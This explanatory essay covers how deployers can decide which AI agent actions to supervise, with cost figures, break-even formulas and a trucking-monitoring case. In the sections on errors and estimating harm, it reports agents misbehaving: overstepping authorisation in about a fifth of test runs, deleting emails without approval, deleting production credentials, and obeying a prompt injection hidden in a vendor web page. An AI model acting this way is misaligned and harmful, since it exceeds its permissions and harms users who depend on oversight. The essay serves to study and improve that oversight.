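# Which AI agent actions to supervise, and how the answer changes with the cost of monitoring

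## Supervised and unsupervised actions, and what supervision costs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts, such as editing code, filling in web forms, sending messages and spending money, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text. An agent's deployer, the person or organisation that puts it to work and answers for its use, checks only some of these actions. An action is supervised if a person or program checks it and can stop, undo or penalise it. It is unsupervised if no person or program checks it, even if a computer keeps a record. Every check takes time or money, so deployers have to choose which actions to supervise, and the best choice may change as checking takes more or less of either.

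Suppose a small design studio asks an agent to close out a finished project. The agent reads the budget file, edits a wrong total in it, runs a script that builds the final report, emails the report to the client, pays a freelancer's invoice, and deletes the database of working data. The job takes a few minutes. Which of these six actions should somebody check?

A natural starting point is to supervise emails, payments and deletions, which are hard to reverse, and leave reading and editing unsupervised. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* takes a similar approach. Its list of irreversible actions includes sending communications, starting financial transactions and deleting or overwriting data. The paper also takes into account the stakes of an action and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design lets it do, such as keeping a memory between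 sessions or choosing its own tools.

The studio can't judge an action's risk by its name alone. Deleting a database that has a fresh backup is a nuisance at worst, while editing a file with no saved earlier version permanently erases whatever the edit replaces. Reading a file can lead to harm if it contains the client's bank details, because the agent can then paste them into an email. Running a script is hard to classify because a single command can set off fifty others. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a coding agent whose work a person reviews at the end. That review comes too late if the agent's tests have already called outside services, or if one of its commands has exposed a secret such as a password.

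To decide whether to check an action, the studio has to compare the cost of checking it with the expected loss from leaving it unchecked, which is the probability that the action is harmful times the harm it would do. The studio must first know which kinds of checks are available and what they cost.

### Approving, watching, reviewing, or leaving alone

Under prior approval, the agent waits to act until a person or a program allows the action. Under live monitoring, the agent acts while a watcher can interrupt it. After-the-fact review means inspecting finished actions, or a sample of them. A deployer can also leave an action unsupervised. How much each form of supervision achieves depends heavily on the action.

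| Action | Prior approval | Live monitoring | After-the-fact review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the budget file | Many interruptions for little gain | Can cut off a bulk download partway | Can find improper access, but nobody can unread the data |
| Edit the file | Rarely needed if old versions survive | Can halt a run of bad edits | Works well: restore the old version |
| Run the script | Helps if the reviewer can tell what the script will do | Works well if the script runs for minutes | Depends on what the script touched |
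| Email the client | Works well: someone reads the draft | Almost no time to interrupt | Leaves room for a correction and an apology |
| Pay the invoice | Works well: someone compares payee and amount | Works if the bank holds the payment for a while | Finds the error; the refund depends on the payee |
| Delete the database | Works well | Usually too fast | Works only with a backup |

Live monitoring works only for actions that take time. An email sends instantly, so a person who watches it go is reviewing it after the fact. When actions are quick, it is more useful to monitor the sequence of actions. Partnership on AI describes automated systems that follow an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and then either halt the agent or call in a person. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan suggests flagging financial transactions above a certain sum for the user to review. This combines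 live monitoring with prior approval, because a program watches all payments and the user approves the large ones before they go through. Chan also notes that real-time monitoring works best when the overseer can judge a flagged action quickly. That is easy for a payment to an unknown account but hard for a subtly misleading paragraph in a client report.

A person who must approve every click in advance might as well do the work, and a long stream of requests also wears down their attention. Shi and DiFranzo would have the agent pause for approval immediately before the step that is hard to reverse. For an agent that books flights, they want the request to show the exact itinerary, the final price, the travellers affected and the restrictions on the ticket. Asking only "shall I proceed?" makes the user responsible for the decision but gives them almost no information to base it on. Likewise,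 a person approving the studio's invoice needs to see the payee and the amount to judge the request.

After-the-fact review can catch some harm that the other forms in the table miss, even though it looks like the weakest of them. As Chan points out in arguing for activity logs, some harm only becomes recognisable long after the action. For example, a reviewer at the moment of payment cannot see that a supplier's invoices have risen by 2% a month for a year.

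### Noticing a bad action and being able to act on it

Supervision requires both monitoring (noticing what the agent does) and enforcement (being able to stop, undo or penalise it). People often build the monitoring but only assume they have the enforcement.

If the studio's accounting software records every payment but nobody reads the record, the payments are unsupervised. When the agent pays the freelancer twice, the record contains both payments, but the studio still loses the money. If a bookkeeper checks the record every Friday and can reclaim a duplicate payment, the studio has after-the-fact review. If the bookkeeper reads the record but can neither reclaim money nor change what the agent may do, the studio has monitoring without enforcement and can only find out how much it lost.

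Fining a piece of software achieves nothing, so penalties for an agent's actions work through people who have something to lose. In practice, the deployer withdraws some of the agent's permissions or drops the product, or a client, a court or a regulator makes the deployer pay.

Chan argues that recorded information reduces risk only if someone has a process for using it. Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that accountability requires an audience that can question an actor and demand a correction. A log can serve as evidence for that audience but cannot replace it.

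They also tried to measure the imbalance by coding which controls a reader could clearly identify in 63 public documents about agent systems (46 research papers and 17 others, mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks). Records of what the agent did were clear in 37 documents, the placement of a checkpoint before a consequential action in 6, a checker independent of the agent in 4, and a way to recover from a bad action in 2. A single coder worked on a sample chosen for its detail, and the counts cover only what the documents disclose. Companies may well have controls they do not write about. Still, coding noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 37 to 2. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed work up to the end of August 2026 and found a similar imbalance, with good evidence that agents can do more things but much thinner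 evidence that anyone can verify the results or recover from failures. They warn against treating the availability of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

Reading an agent's log may not catch many of its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants given the usual step-by-step trace missed small errors with large effects. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A deployer who counts trace-reading as supervision should probably assume a modest catch rate (the share of harmful actions that a check stops) until it has evidence of a better one.

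### Knowing who did what

Supervision requires logs, or at least a trustworthy record of which actions happened and who took them, but logging alone is not supervision. Identifying who took an action is harder than it sounds.

An agent often works through a person's account. If the studio's agent logs in to the bank as the owner, the bank sees the owner paying an invoice. It cannot apply a stricter limit to the agent, and a later reviewer cannot separate the agent's payments from the owner's. Chan proposes agent identifiers, markers that let a person or program know that it is dealing with an agent. A deployer might send the bank a unique ID with each transaction, and the bank might refuse agents without one. Identification is easiest when a company runs the agent on its customers' behalf, because the company already sees all of the agent's inputs and outputs. When users run agents on their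 own machines, they have to identify the agents themselves, and some will not do it.

Software companies have already run into the problem. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where coding agents proposed changes through people's accounts. The company's records did not show whether reviewers knew when an agent had prepared a change under a colleague's name, so the researchers had to ask the two engineers directly. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, had better data, from a mid-sized software company that labels AI-written changes. But they could not see how the company attached the label, and they had to identify automated accounts from usernames, repetitive text and other signs, settling doubtful cases by hand. If researchers with full access to a company's records have to investigate this much, a manager trying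 to review "what the agents did last week" will have to as well.

Keeping records also creates privacy and security risks. A full trace of an agent's work may contain passwords, private messages and a fairly complete picture of an employee's day. Shi and DiFranzo argue for giving developers, auditors and affected people separate views of the data, and for limiting how long anyone keeps it. These protections take work to design and maintain.

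### The parts of a review's cost

Review cost means everything spent on checking one action, most obviously the reviewer's time. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts the average cost of an hour's work in private industry, including benefits, at $46.89 in June 2026, or about 78 cents a minute. At that rate, if a bookkeeper spends one minute on each of the studio's six actions, the checking costs about $4.70. Skilled reviewers cost more. The Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* puts median pay for software developers and testers together at $64.44 an hour, excluding benefits. If benefits make up 30% of the total, as they do across private industry, a minute of a developer's time costs an employer around $1.50.

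Supervision also delays the agent's work. If a one-minute approval sits in an inbox over lunch, it delays the task by an hour, along with anything that depends on it. Delay matters little for a report due next week but a great deal when an agent is responding to a server failure. Automated checks cause much less delay. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) measured a simple automated gate that classifies each of an agent's tool calls before the call runs, and found a median delay of 67.6 milliseconds on a laptop, almost all of it from starting the program and passing messages. Across the studio's six actions, the gate would add less than half a second.

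The cost of false alarms is easy to overlook because nobody is billed for it. When a check stops a harmless action, the work halts until somebody clears it or the agent finds a way around the block. If a deployer's agents perform 10,000 harmless actions a day, and all of them pass through an automated check with a 1% false alarm rate, the check stops 100 of them. At two minutes each, clearing them takes 200 minutes of staff time a day and costs about $156 at the average rate above.

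The automated check also uses computing, which AI companies charge for by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, used data from the spending platform Ramp to report that American businesses were paying an effective 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026. If a check reads and writes 5,000 tokens per action, it costs about a third of a cent, and about 230 checks cost as much as one minute of an average worker's time. For the deployer with 10,000 harmless actions, the checks cost $34 a day. The false alarms cost $156, more than four times as much, and halving the price of tokens would save the deployer $17 without reducing the cost of false alarms. The numbers of tokens, stops and minutes are invented, but the conclusion holds for quite a lot of other values.

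Logging and identity systems are the final cost of supervision, and that cost can grow with use. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, the gate wrote a record of every check to a store. With a single store, the gate slowed from about 67 checks a second to under 20 over the first 15,000 checks, and it kept slowing. Starting a fresh store from time to time held the speed at roughly 40 to 55 checks a second. Engineers can solve this problem, but noticing and fixing it adds to the work of supervision.

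### Which of these costs are falling

Computing is getting cheaper, but the decline may not last. The price that Roytburg reports had fallen 41% from its peak of $1.15 in March 2026. Part of that drop comes from customers switching to simpler models, so the price of any particular model fell by less. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found at the end of November that token prices had plunged over the year while the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run AI models, had risen. He attributes the plunge to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Deployers benefit whatever the cause, but a five-year plan can rely less on a price war than on a fall in production costs.

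The longer record suggests that a good deal depends on how clever the check has to be. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because those models are larger and generate more text before they answer. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, splits the market by price and gets a compatible picture. Prices of the cheapest models halved about every 1.1 years, and those of mid-priced models every 1.55 years, while the most expensive models showed no steady decline at all. (The fitted curves are loose even for the cheap models, so the half-lives are rough.)

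How this affects the cost of supervision depends on the action. Checking whether a payment goes to a known supplier is a task of fixed difficulty, so it should keep getting cheaper. But checking whether a long script written by the newest model does anything it shouldn't may require a checker nearly as capable as that model, and there is no good evidence that such checkers are getting cheaper.

The computing cost of one family of automated checks has fallen substantially. Anthropic screens conversations with its models for dangerous content, and its first screening system raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the increase at about 1% for the replacement, which the paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes in full. Earlier work by Anthropic had put the cost of using a separate, smaller model as a filter at about 25%, and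 found that reusing computation the main model had already done was far cheaper. These figures are for checks on text. They are also shares of the cost of running the model, so a 1% check costs ten times as much on a model that costs ten times as much to run.

Other automated checks add far more than 1% overhead. *Sherlock* (2025) measured programs that verify an agent's output by calling a language model again, sometimes over several rounds. A single verifier on a single output could multiply the cost by up to 53.2 and the waiting time by up to 28.9. Those are the worst cases across several tasks and methods, but a deployer who verified every step of a job would incur the overhead repeatedly. Partnership on AI gives an estimate between these extremes, that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

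Human time shows no sign of getting cheaper. Median pay for US software developers was $135,980 in May 2025, up from the $133,080 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for May 2024. Private employers' compensation costs rose 3.3% in the year to June 2026, according to the Bureau's *Compensation costs for private industry workers up 3.3 percent* (2026). Inflation accounts for some or all of these modest rises, but their direction matters more than their size, because token prices fell 41% over six months.

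Agents also put more pressure on reviewers' time by producing more to review. The company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The effect may be milder elsewhere, since this was a single company that was unusually keen on AI and had no cap on spending on AI tools. But the pattern is what one would expect when automated review gets cheaper, human review does not, and the amount to check doubles.

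It is less clear whether each review takes longer when an AI wrote the work. At the same company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from all five agents it examined were accepted faster on average than human ones, although changes from four of them drew more comments. It suggests that agents' changes may be smaller and more focused. At He and colleagues' company, by contrast, the extra changes had grown larger. If that explanation is right, the size of a change affects delay at least as much as who wrote it.

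Adding an automated reviewer also does little to clear the queue. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) followed code changes that GitHub's Copilot had reviewed. At any given moment, they were only about 4% more likely to be accepted than changes it had not reviewed, and when a bot had written the change, the chance was 21.5% lower. The comparison is observational, and bots may simply write worse code. Still, the results give deployers little reason to expect that automated review will save people from having to judge the changes themselves.

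*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic model on this divergence. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially with computing power and accumulated knowledge, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and firms find it profitable to deploy work that nobody has verified. The trends above fit the falling cost of automation well, but the claim about verification depends on it remaining a human job. Programs already do some of it, though Catalini and colleagues argue that AI systems checking other AI systems share blind spots and create false confidence. Better tools could also help people check faster, as the new interface in the user studies did, but unless accuracy improves too, people will only do the same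 mediocre check in less time.

### Where the checking goes when nobody watches

So far, the cost of a check has meant its cost at the moment of the action. A deployer who removes the check saves that cost but may take on some of the work before or after the action. Shi and DiFranzo call this the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but the verification they used to do shifts to deciding beforehand what the agent may touch and to validating and repairing the results afterwards.

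If the studio's owner gets tired of approving the agent's actions and turns off the requests, someone has to decide in advance what the agent may do. For example, it may pay invoices up to $500 from suppliers already on file, email clients but not attach financial records, and delete a database only after a backup exists. Someone also has to give the agent an account with those limits, revisit them when a new supplier appears, and compare the bank statement with the invoices at the end of the month. When the wrong report reaches a client, someone has to call to explain.

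Repair is often only partial. Version control can restore every file that a coding agent changed, but it cannot undo a message the agent sent or a release that others have already copied. The people who make the repairs may also not be the ones who saved time. Shi and DiFranzo stress that the operator keeps the efficiency gain while users and third parties carry much of the burden of proving that something went wrong. A traveller whose ticket an agent cancelled on somebody else's instructions may not know that an agent was involved.

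The argument is persuasive as a description, but Shi and DiFranzo do not measure how many hours move, and the total could shrink even as the work shifts. There is some evidence that it can. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review fell by about 20 percentage points, but the rates at which engineers undid accepted changes or made later fixes stayed flat through April 2026. Automated review also expanded enormously over that period, so checking moved to software more than it disappeared. Some faults in code also take longer than a few months to surface.

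The displaced costs also behave differently from the ones they replace. The thousandth approval costs about as much as the first. Writing a sensible payment limit takes an afternoon, and the limit then covers every payment the agent makes until circumstances change, so a deployer with 10,000 payments a month can justify spending far more time on permissions than one with ten. The cost of repair depends on how often the agent fails and how bad the failures are. No amount of money spent afterwards will recover the data from the studio's database without a backup.

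## When an action is worth supervising

Checking an action pays when the loss it prevents is, on average, larger than everything the check costs. Suppose an action is harmful with probability p and would then cause a loss of L, so that its expected loss is p·L. A check with a catch rate of q prevents p·q·L of that loss, and costs c whether or not anything is wrong. It also stops a share f of harmless actions (its false alarm rate), and each of those stops costs d. The action is harmless with probability 1−p, so false alarms cost (1−p)·f·d on average. The deployer should therefore check the action if

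p·q·L > c + (1−p)·f·d

Without false alarms, this simplifies to p·L > c/q. Here c/q is the break-even point, the expected loss above which checking an action is worth the cost. The break-even point halves if the review cost halves, and doubles if the catch rate halves. A cheap check can therefore be worth using on fewer actions than an expensive one if it catches much less. For example, a 10-cent check that catches 2% of harmful actions breaks even at $5, while a $1 check that catches half of them breaks even at $2.

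The same rule applies to live monitoring and after-the-fact review, as long as q includes only the harm that supervision prevents. If a bookkeeper finds every duplicate payment on Friday but recovers only 60% of the money, q is 0.6.

### The design studio's break-even points

In this example, three of the actions that the design studio's agent performs each have a 1% chance of being harmful. A bad file edit costs $5 to fix, a wrong payment loses $1,000, and losing the project database means $50,000 of repeated work. The expected losses are then $0.05, $10 and $500. If a review costs $1 and catches half of the harmful actions, it breaks even at an expected loss of $2. The table, which ignores false alarms, shows what happens when the review becomes cheaper, more expensive or less effective.

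| Review cost | Catch rate | Break-even point | File edit ($0.05) | Payment ($10) | Deletion ($500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | $2 | Leave | Check | Check |
| $0.01 | 50% | $0.02 | Check | Check | Check |
| $10 | 50% | $20 | Leave | Leave | Check |
| $1 | 10% | $10 | Leave | Either | Check |

The studio should supervise the deletion in every row. With a catch rate of 50%, it should skip the review only if it costs more than $250. The payment is much more sensitive to price and catch rate. Reviewing it isn't worthwhile when reviews cost $10, and exactly breaks even with a catch rate of 10%, so a careless reviewer weakens the case for checking almost as much as a tenfold rise in price. That should worry deployers, because they know what they pay reviewers but rarely know what share of harmful actions those reviewers catch.

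False alarms change the result for the file edit in the second row. A check that costs one cent is almost certainly a program. Suppose it has a 1% false alarm rate, and clearing each false alarm takes two minutes of staff time, or about $1.56. False alarms then add about 1.56 cents per edit, which brings the total to about 2.56 cents. The check prevents 2.5 cents of loss, so it costs slightly more than it saves.

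Even if computing were free, the break-even point for this check would stop falling at about 3 cents. Below that, the studio can extend supervision only by using a check with fewer false alarms, or by clearing them faster. (A program that stops some bad payments also leaves less for a person to catch, so adding one check lowers the value of the next.)

### Chow's rule

A version of this rule comes from pattern recognition, where a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, can either guess every time or decline the hard cases and leave them to a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when to decline. If a correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1, and declining costs some c in between, the classifier should decline whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection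 Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two categories and c = 0.2, where the classifier should answer only if it is at least 80% sure.

For an agent's actions, the categories are harmless and harmful. Allowing an action amounts to guessing that it is harmless, blocking it amounts to guessing that it is harmful, and asking a person amounts to declining to guess. With c = 0.2, a program should allow actions whose probability of harm is below 20%, block those above 80%, and ask about the rest. The lower threshold is the break-even rule for a perfect reviewer (q = 1 and no false alarms), which is to ask when p > c/L, with L set to 1.

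The upper boundary means that very suspicious actions need no human review either. Suppose that blocking a legitimate payment costs the studio $20 in late fees and apologies, and allowing a bad one costs $1,000. Asking a perfect reviewer for $1 is the cheapest option when p is between 0.1% and 95%. If the review costs $10, that range shrinks to between 1% and 50%, and the program allows or blocks some payments that a person would have reviewed at $1. At $20 the range disappears, and the program should always decide by itself. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, gives the same limit for classifiers. The penalty for declining to predict must be smaller than the penalty for an error, or the classifier might as well always predict.

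*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. A deployer might set different thresholds for payments and deletions, since its estimates for one may be much more accurate than for the other.

The deployer doesn't need an exact probability, though. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, it only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability falls on. With the $2 break-even point, the studio would still be right to check a deletion if it had overestimated the expected loss by a factor of 250, and to leave a file edit unchecked if it had underestimated the loss by a factor of 40. The margin for payments is only a factor of 5, so the studio should focus on improving that estimate.

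### Errors that spread

The break-even rule treats each action separately, but an agent can repeat one mistake many times. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would probably have placed one bad order.

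They propose a simple model of the problem. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c_r the cost of one review, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action when errors do not spread, and β the strength of the spreading. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c_r(1−a) + ha(1+βa)

The first term is the cost of reviews. The second is the harm from unreviewed actions, which grows faster than a because unreviewed errors feed into other unreviewed actions. To find the cheapest share, differentiate T with respect to a and set the result to zero:

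−c_r + h + 2βha = 0, so a* = (c_r − h)/(2βh)

This is a minimum because the second derivative, 2βh, is positive. If a* is below 0, the deployer should review everything, and if a* is above 1, the deployer should review nothing. When β = 0, the formula does not apply, and the model reduces to the break-even rule for a perfect reviewer, which is to review everything if h is greater than c_r and nothing otherwise.

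The 2 appears in the formula because leaving one more action unreviewed adds the harm from that action and also makes every other unreviewed action slightly more dangerous. A manager who considers only the harm from the next action will therefore leave too many unreviewed.

With β = 1.5, the best unreviewed share is 0.78 when h is 0.3 times the review cost and 0.08 when it is 0.8 times the cost. (The book describes the first ratio as "a third", but a third would give 0.67.) Lowering the review cost has the same effect as raising the harm. If h is 30 cents, the deployer should review 22% of actions when a review costs $1 and 92% when it costs 37.5 cents. Without spreading, the same price cut would change nothing, because a review would still cost more than the harm it prevents.

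Full autonomy can be optimal even when errors spread, if the cost of review is high enough relative to the harm. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that only partial autonomy is worthwhile when errors spread and harm is below review cost. But in their formula, the optimal share of unreviewed actions, a*, reaches 1 when c_r ≥ h(1+2β), where c_r is the cost of a review, h is the harm from an unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors spread. With β = 1.5, full autonomy is optimal once a review costs at least four times the harm. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share q, and the missed errors spread like unreviewed ones, the condition becomes c_r ≥ qh(1+2β). For reviewers who catch half of the errors, the threshold falls to twice the harm.

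A deployer can be quite wrong about what share of actions to review and still lose little, provided it does not leave everything unreviewed when h is high. If a review costs $1 and h is 30 cents, the best share costs 73 cents per action, reviewing nothing costs 75 cents, and reviewing everything costs $1. If h is 80 cents, the best share costs 99 cents per action, reviewing everything costs $1, and reviewing nothing costs $2.

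No one has estimated these parameters in a real deployment, as the book acknowledges, so the model is only a qualitative guide. It also leaves out timing. In the purchasing example, reviewing one order each week would have limited the damage to about ten orders, while reviewing the same number of orders at the end of the month would have prevented none of it. The model also treats all actions as equally risky, although a sensible deployer would review the riskiest ones first. If reviewers are fully booked, reviewing a file edit means leaving something else, such as a payment, unreviewed.

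### Estimating the probability of harm

All of this assumes that the deployer knows p and L. The closest thing to a general measurement of p is in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested how often agents exceed what their users have authorised. They collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task ran in a simulated environment where the agent could overstep but did not need to in order to finish the job. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent publishes sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account, and then reports the correct fix.

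Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst.

The studio can't simply set p to 19.2%. The tasks come from known failures and contain some pressure to overstep, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. But the researchers counted only the oversteps they had specified for each task, and agents may have committed others. The figure is also a rate per run. If a run contained ten independent actions, each equally likely to overstep, the rate per action would be about 2%. And 36.6% of the oversteps occurred in tasks without a direct safety or privacy harm.

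The comparisons within the experiment are more useful than the headline rate. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so caused direct harm and in 20.8% when it did not. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the experiment does not show that agents take more care when more is at stake, which would make p fall as L rises. If p stays roughly level, expected loss rises in proportion to L, and a deployer can rank actions mostly by the size of the possible loss.

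Deployers also could not lower p much by having the agent reason more, since the overstep rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Checking only whether the agent finished the job would miss oversteps, because 19.1% of completed runs contained one.

The rate was lower in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing, at 14.0% compared with 21.6% in the other runs. Zhang and colleagues did not assign agents to ask or not, so the questions may not have caused the difference. Their simulated user also replied every time and refused every overstep the agent proposed, which a busy person can't be expected to do.

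Even a rough range for p can settle whether many tasks are worth reviewing. Suppose that reviewing a whole task costs $1 and catches half of the oversteps. At an overstep rate of 10.5%, the review pays for itself if an overstep would cost more than $19. At 26.6%, it does so above $7.50. The choice of model and framework affects the decision only when an overstep would cost between those two amounts.

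A deployer can also estimate p from its own records. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, did something similar with a log of 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company. They built a simulated agent that takes whichever step employees most often took in the same situation, and tested it on later cases. Its estimated accuracy was within 3.4 percentage points of its actual accuracy on average. Accuracy in this study means doing what the employees did, which is not quite the same as avoiding harm. An error of 3.4 points would also be far too large for the studio, because a wrong payment loses $1,000, so at a break-even point of $2 the studio should check payments whenever p is above 0.2%.

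It is even harder to estimate p for rare situations. When Pal and Bhattacharya described each situation more fully, including the sum involved and whether a person or a system was acting, the number of distinct situations rose from 42 to 668. About 12.5% of decisions then fell into situations with fewer than 1,000 past examples, and 1.7% into situations with fewer than 50. Fifty examples give very little information about a small p. If the studio's agent made 50 payments, it would have a 61% chance of making no mistakes if p were 1%, and a 95% chance if p were 0.1%.

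They propose sending a decision to a person if any one of three conditions holds: it has too few precedents, past employees chose many different next steps, or a lot of money is involved. Under the break-even rule, by contrast, a very small p can cancel out a very large L, which is dangerous when p is a guess.

Tests can also mislead if the real job differs from the test. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On Yue's much larger real inbox, the agent began deleting emails without approval, apparently because the instruction had dropped out of its working memory.

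### Reversible actions, and steps that add up

The loss L depends heavily on whether somebody can undo the action. Suppose the studio has a backup of its database, and restoring it takes an hour of somebody's time, which costs about $47. With p at 1%, the expected loss per deletion falls from $500 to 47 cents, well below the $2 break-even point, so the studio no longer needs to check deletions even though the price of a review has not changed.

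A backup justifies skipping the check only if it can be restored reliably. If one restoration in fifty fails and the studio then loses the full $50,000, the average loss from a bad deletion is about $1,046. The expected loss is then back above $10, so the deletion needs checking again. An untested backup is therefore a poor reason to remove supervision. Somebody also has to notice the bad deletion before the backup expires, so a reversible action may need a cheap review afterwards even when it does not need prior approval.

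Routine work can include irreversible steps that nobody had in mind. SmarterArticles describes an example from research on coding agents, in which an agent doing a clean-up job deleted the only copy of a file of production credentials. A deployer who had priced "delete temporary files" at a few cents would have been badly wrong about L for that one file. (Some losses, such as a death, may be too large or too uncertain to price at all.)

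Steps that look harmless can also cause harm together, as when an agent reads a client's bank details and then emails a supplier. The p in the rule should therefore be the probability of harm given everything the agent has already done. A check that covers only the current action will use the wrong p, however well it assesses that action.

Small risks also add up in a simpler way. One file edit has an expected loss of 5 cents and is not worth a $1 review. Two hundred edits have an expected loss of $10, and if a person can review the whole batch for $1 and still catch half of the harm, the studio should pay for the review. The review breaks even at 40 edits. The catch rate will probably fall as the batch grows, which limits how large a batch the studio should use.

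Risk also accumulates when work passes through several agents. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover loses 3% of what the user wanted, a chain of five agents loses 14% and one of ten loses 26%. The 3% is illustrative, but a deployer who judged each handover separately would also underestimate the job's risk.

### What truckers' employers did when monitoring became cheap

The rule predicts that as monitoring gets cheaper, more work will be supervised, starting with the work where unobserved mistakes do the most damage. American trucking offers a test. Until on-board computers became available in the late 1980s, trucking companies knew little about how their drivers drove beyond whether they arrived on time. By 1992, a trip recorder cost about $500. It logged speed, braking and fuel use, which the company could read when the truck returned. A system that also reported the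 truck's location and carried messages cost $3,000 to $4,000.

Baker and Hubbard's *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004) used government surveys of 19,308 tractor-trailers in 1987, when almost none had a monitoring device, and 35,204 in 1992. Bad driving is a bigger problem on long trips, because a driver can speed, wear out the engine, take a long break and still arrive on time. By 1992, about 35% of trucks with company drivers that worked 500 miles or more from base had a device, against 7% of those that stayed within 50 miles. Among trucks owned by their drivers, who paid for the wear themselves, the shares were 10% and 4%. Earlier work by Hubbard found that companies also monitored more when the cargo was dangerous. In the rule's terms, companies bought monitoring where p or L was high.

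Fuel savings appear to justify buying trip recorders for trucks on long trips. The study estimated that the better driving the recorders encouraged improved fuel economy by at least 0.16 miles per gallon, although the evidence is only moderately strong. For a truck covering 100,000 miles a year, with fuel at $1 a gallon, that was worth $620 a year, so a $500 recorder paid for itself in about ten months. The study detected no improvement in company trucks that stayed close to base.

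Cheaper monitoring also changed who drove the trucks. A driver who owns the truck has good reason to look after it, but can refuse the return load the company has lined up. Once a recorder could show how an employee drove, companies had less need of owner-drivers. The share of tractor-trailers driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1% between 1987 and 1992. Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of that fall to the recorders.

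The study could not follow individual trucks, so it grouped them by state, product, trailer and distance, and compared changes within each group. In its main estimates, fitting devices to 20% of a group's trucks was associated with an 8% fall in the share of owner-drivers overall, and a 15% fall on long trips.

Companies chose where to install the devices, so something else may have driven both the monitoring and the change in ownership. Baker and Hubbard tried to address this by using differences in cargo to predict which trucks would get devices, and the result still held. But the estimates for short trips have the opposite sign from the one expected, which they attribute to bias from grouping the trucks. A simpler statistical model applied to all the groups gives a small effect that could be zero. The evidence that companies monitored long trips most is stronger than the evidence that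 monitoring caused the change in ownership.

Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, extended the data to 1997 and examined whether businesses used their own trucks or hired outside carriers. Groups whose trip recorder adoption was 20 percentage points higher moved about 2 points further towards in-house trucks. The effect came from goods such as packaged food, where drivers also handle the cargo and a company wants to know how they divide their time. The location and messaging features of the more expensive systems had the opposite effect, because they helped outside carriers find loads to fill their trucks. Switching 20% of trucks from recorders to those systems was associated with a shift of about 3 points towards outside carriers. The effect of cheaper information therefore depended on whether companies used it to monitor drivers or to coordinate them. Baker and Hubbard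 leave open whether this holds outside trucking.

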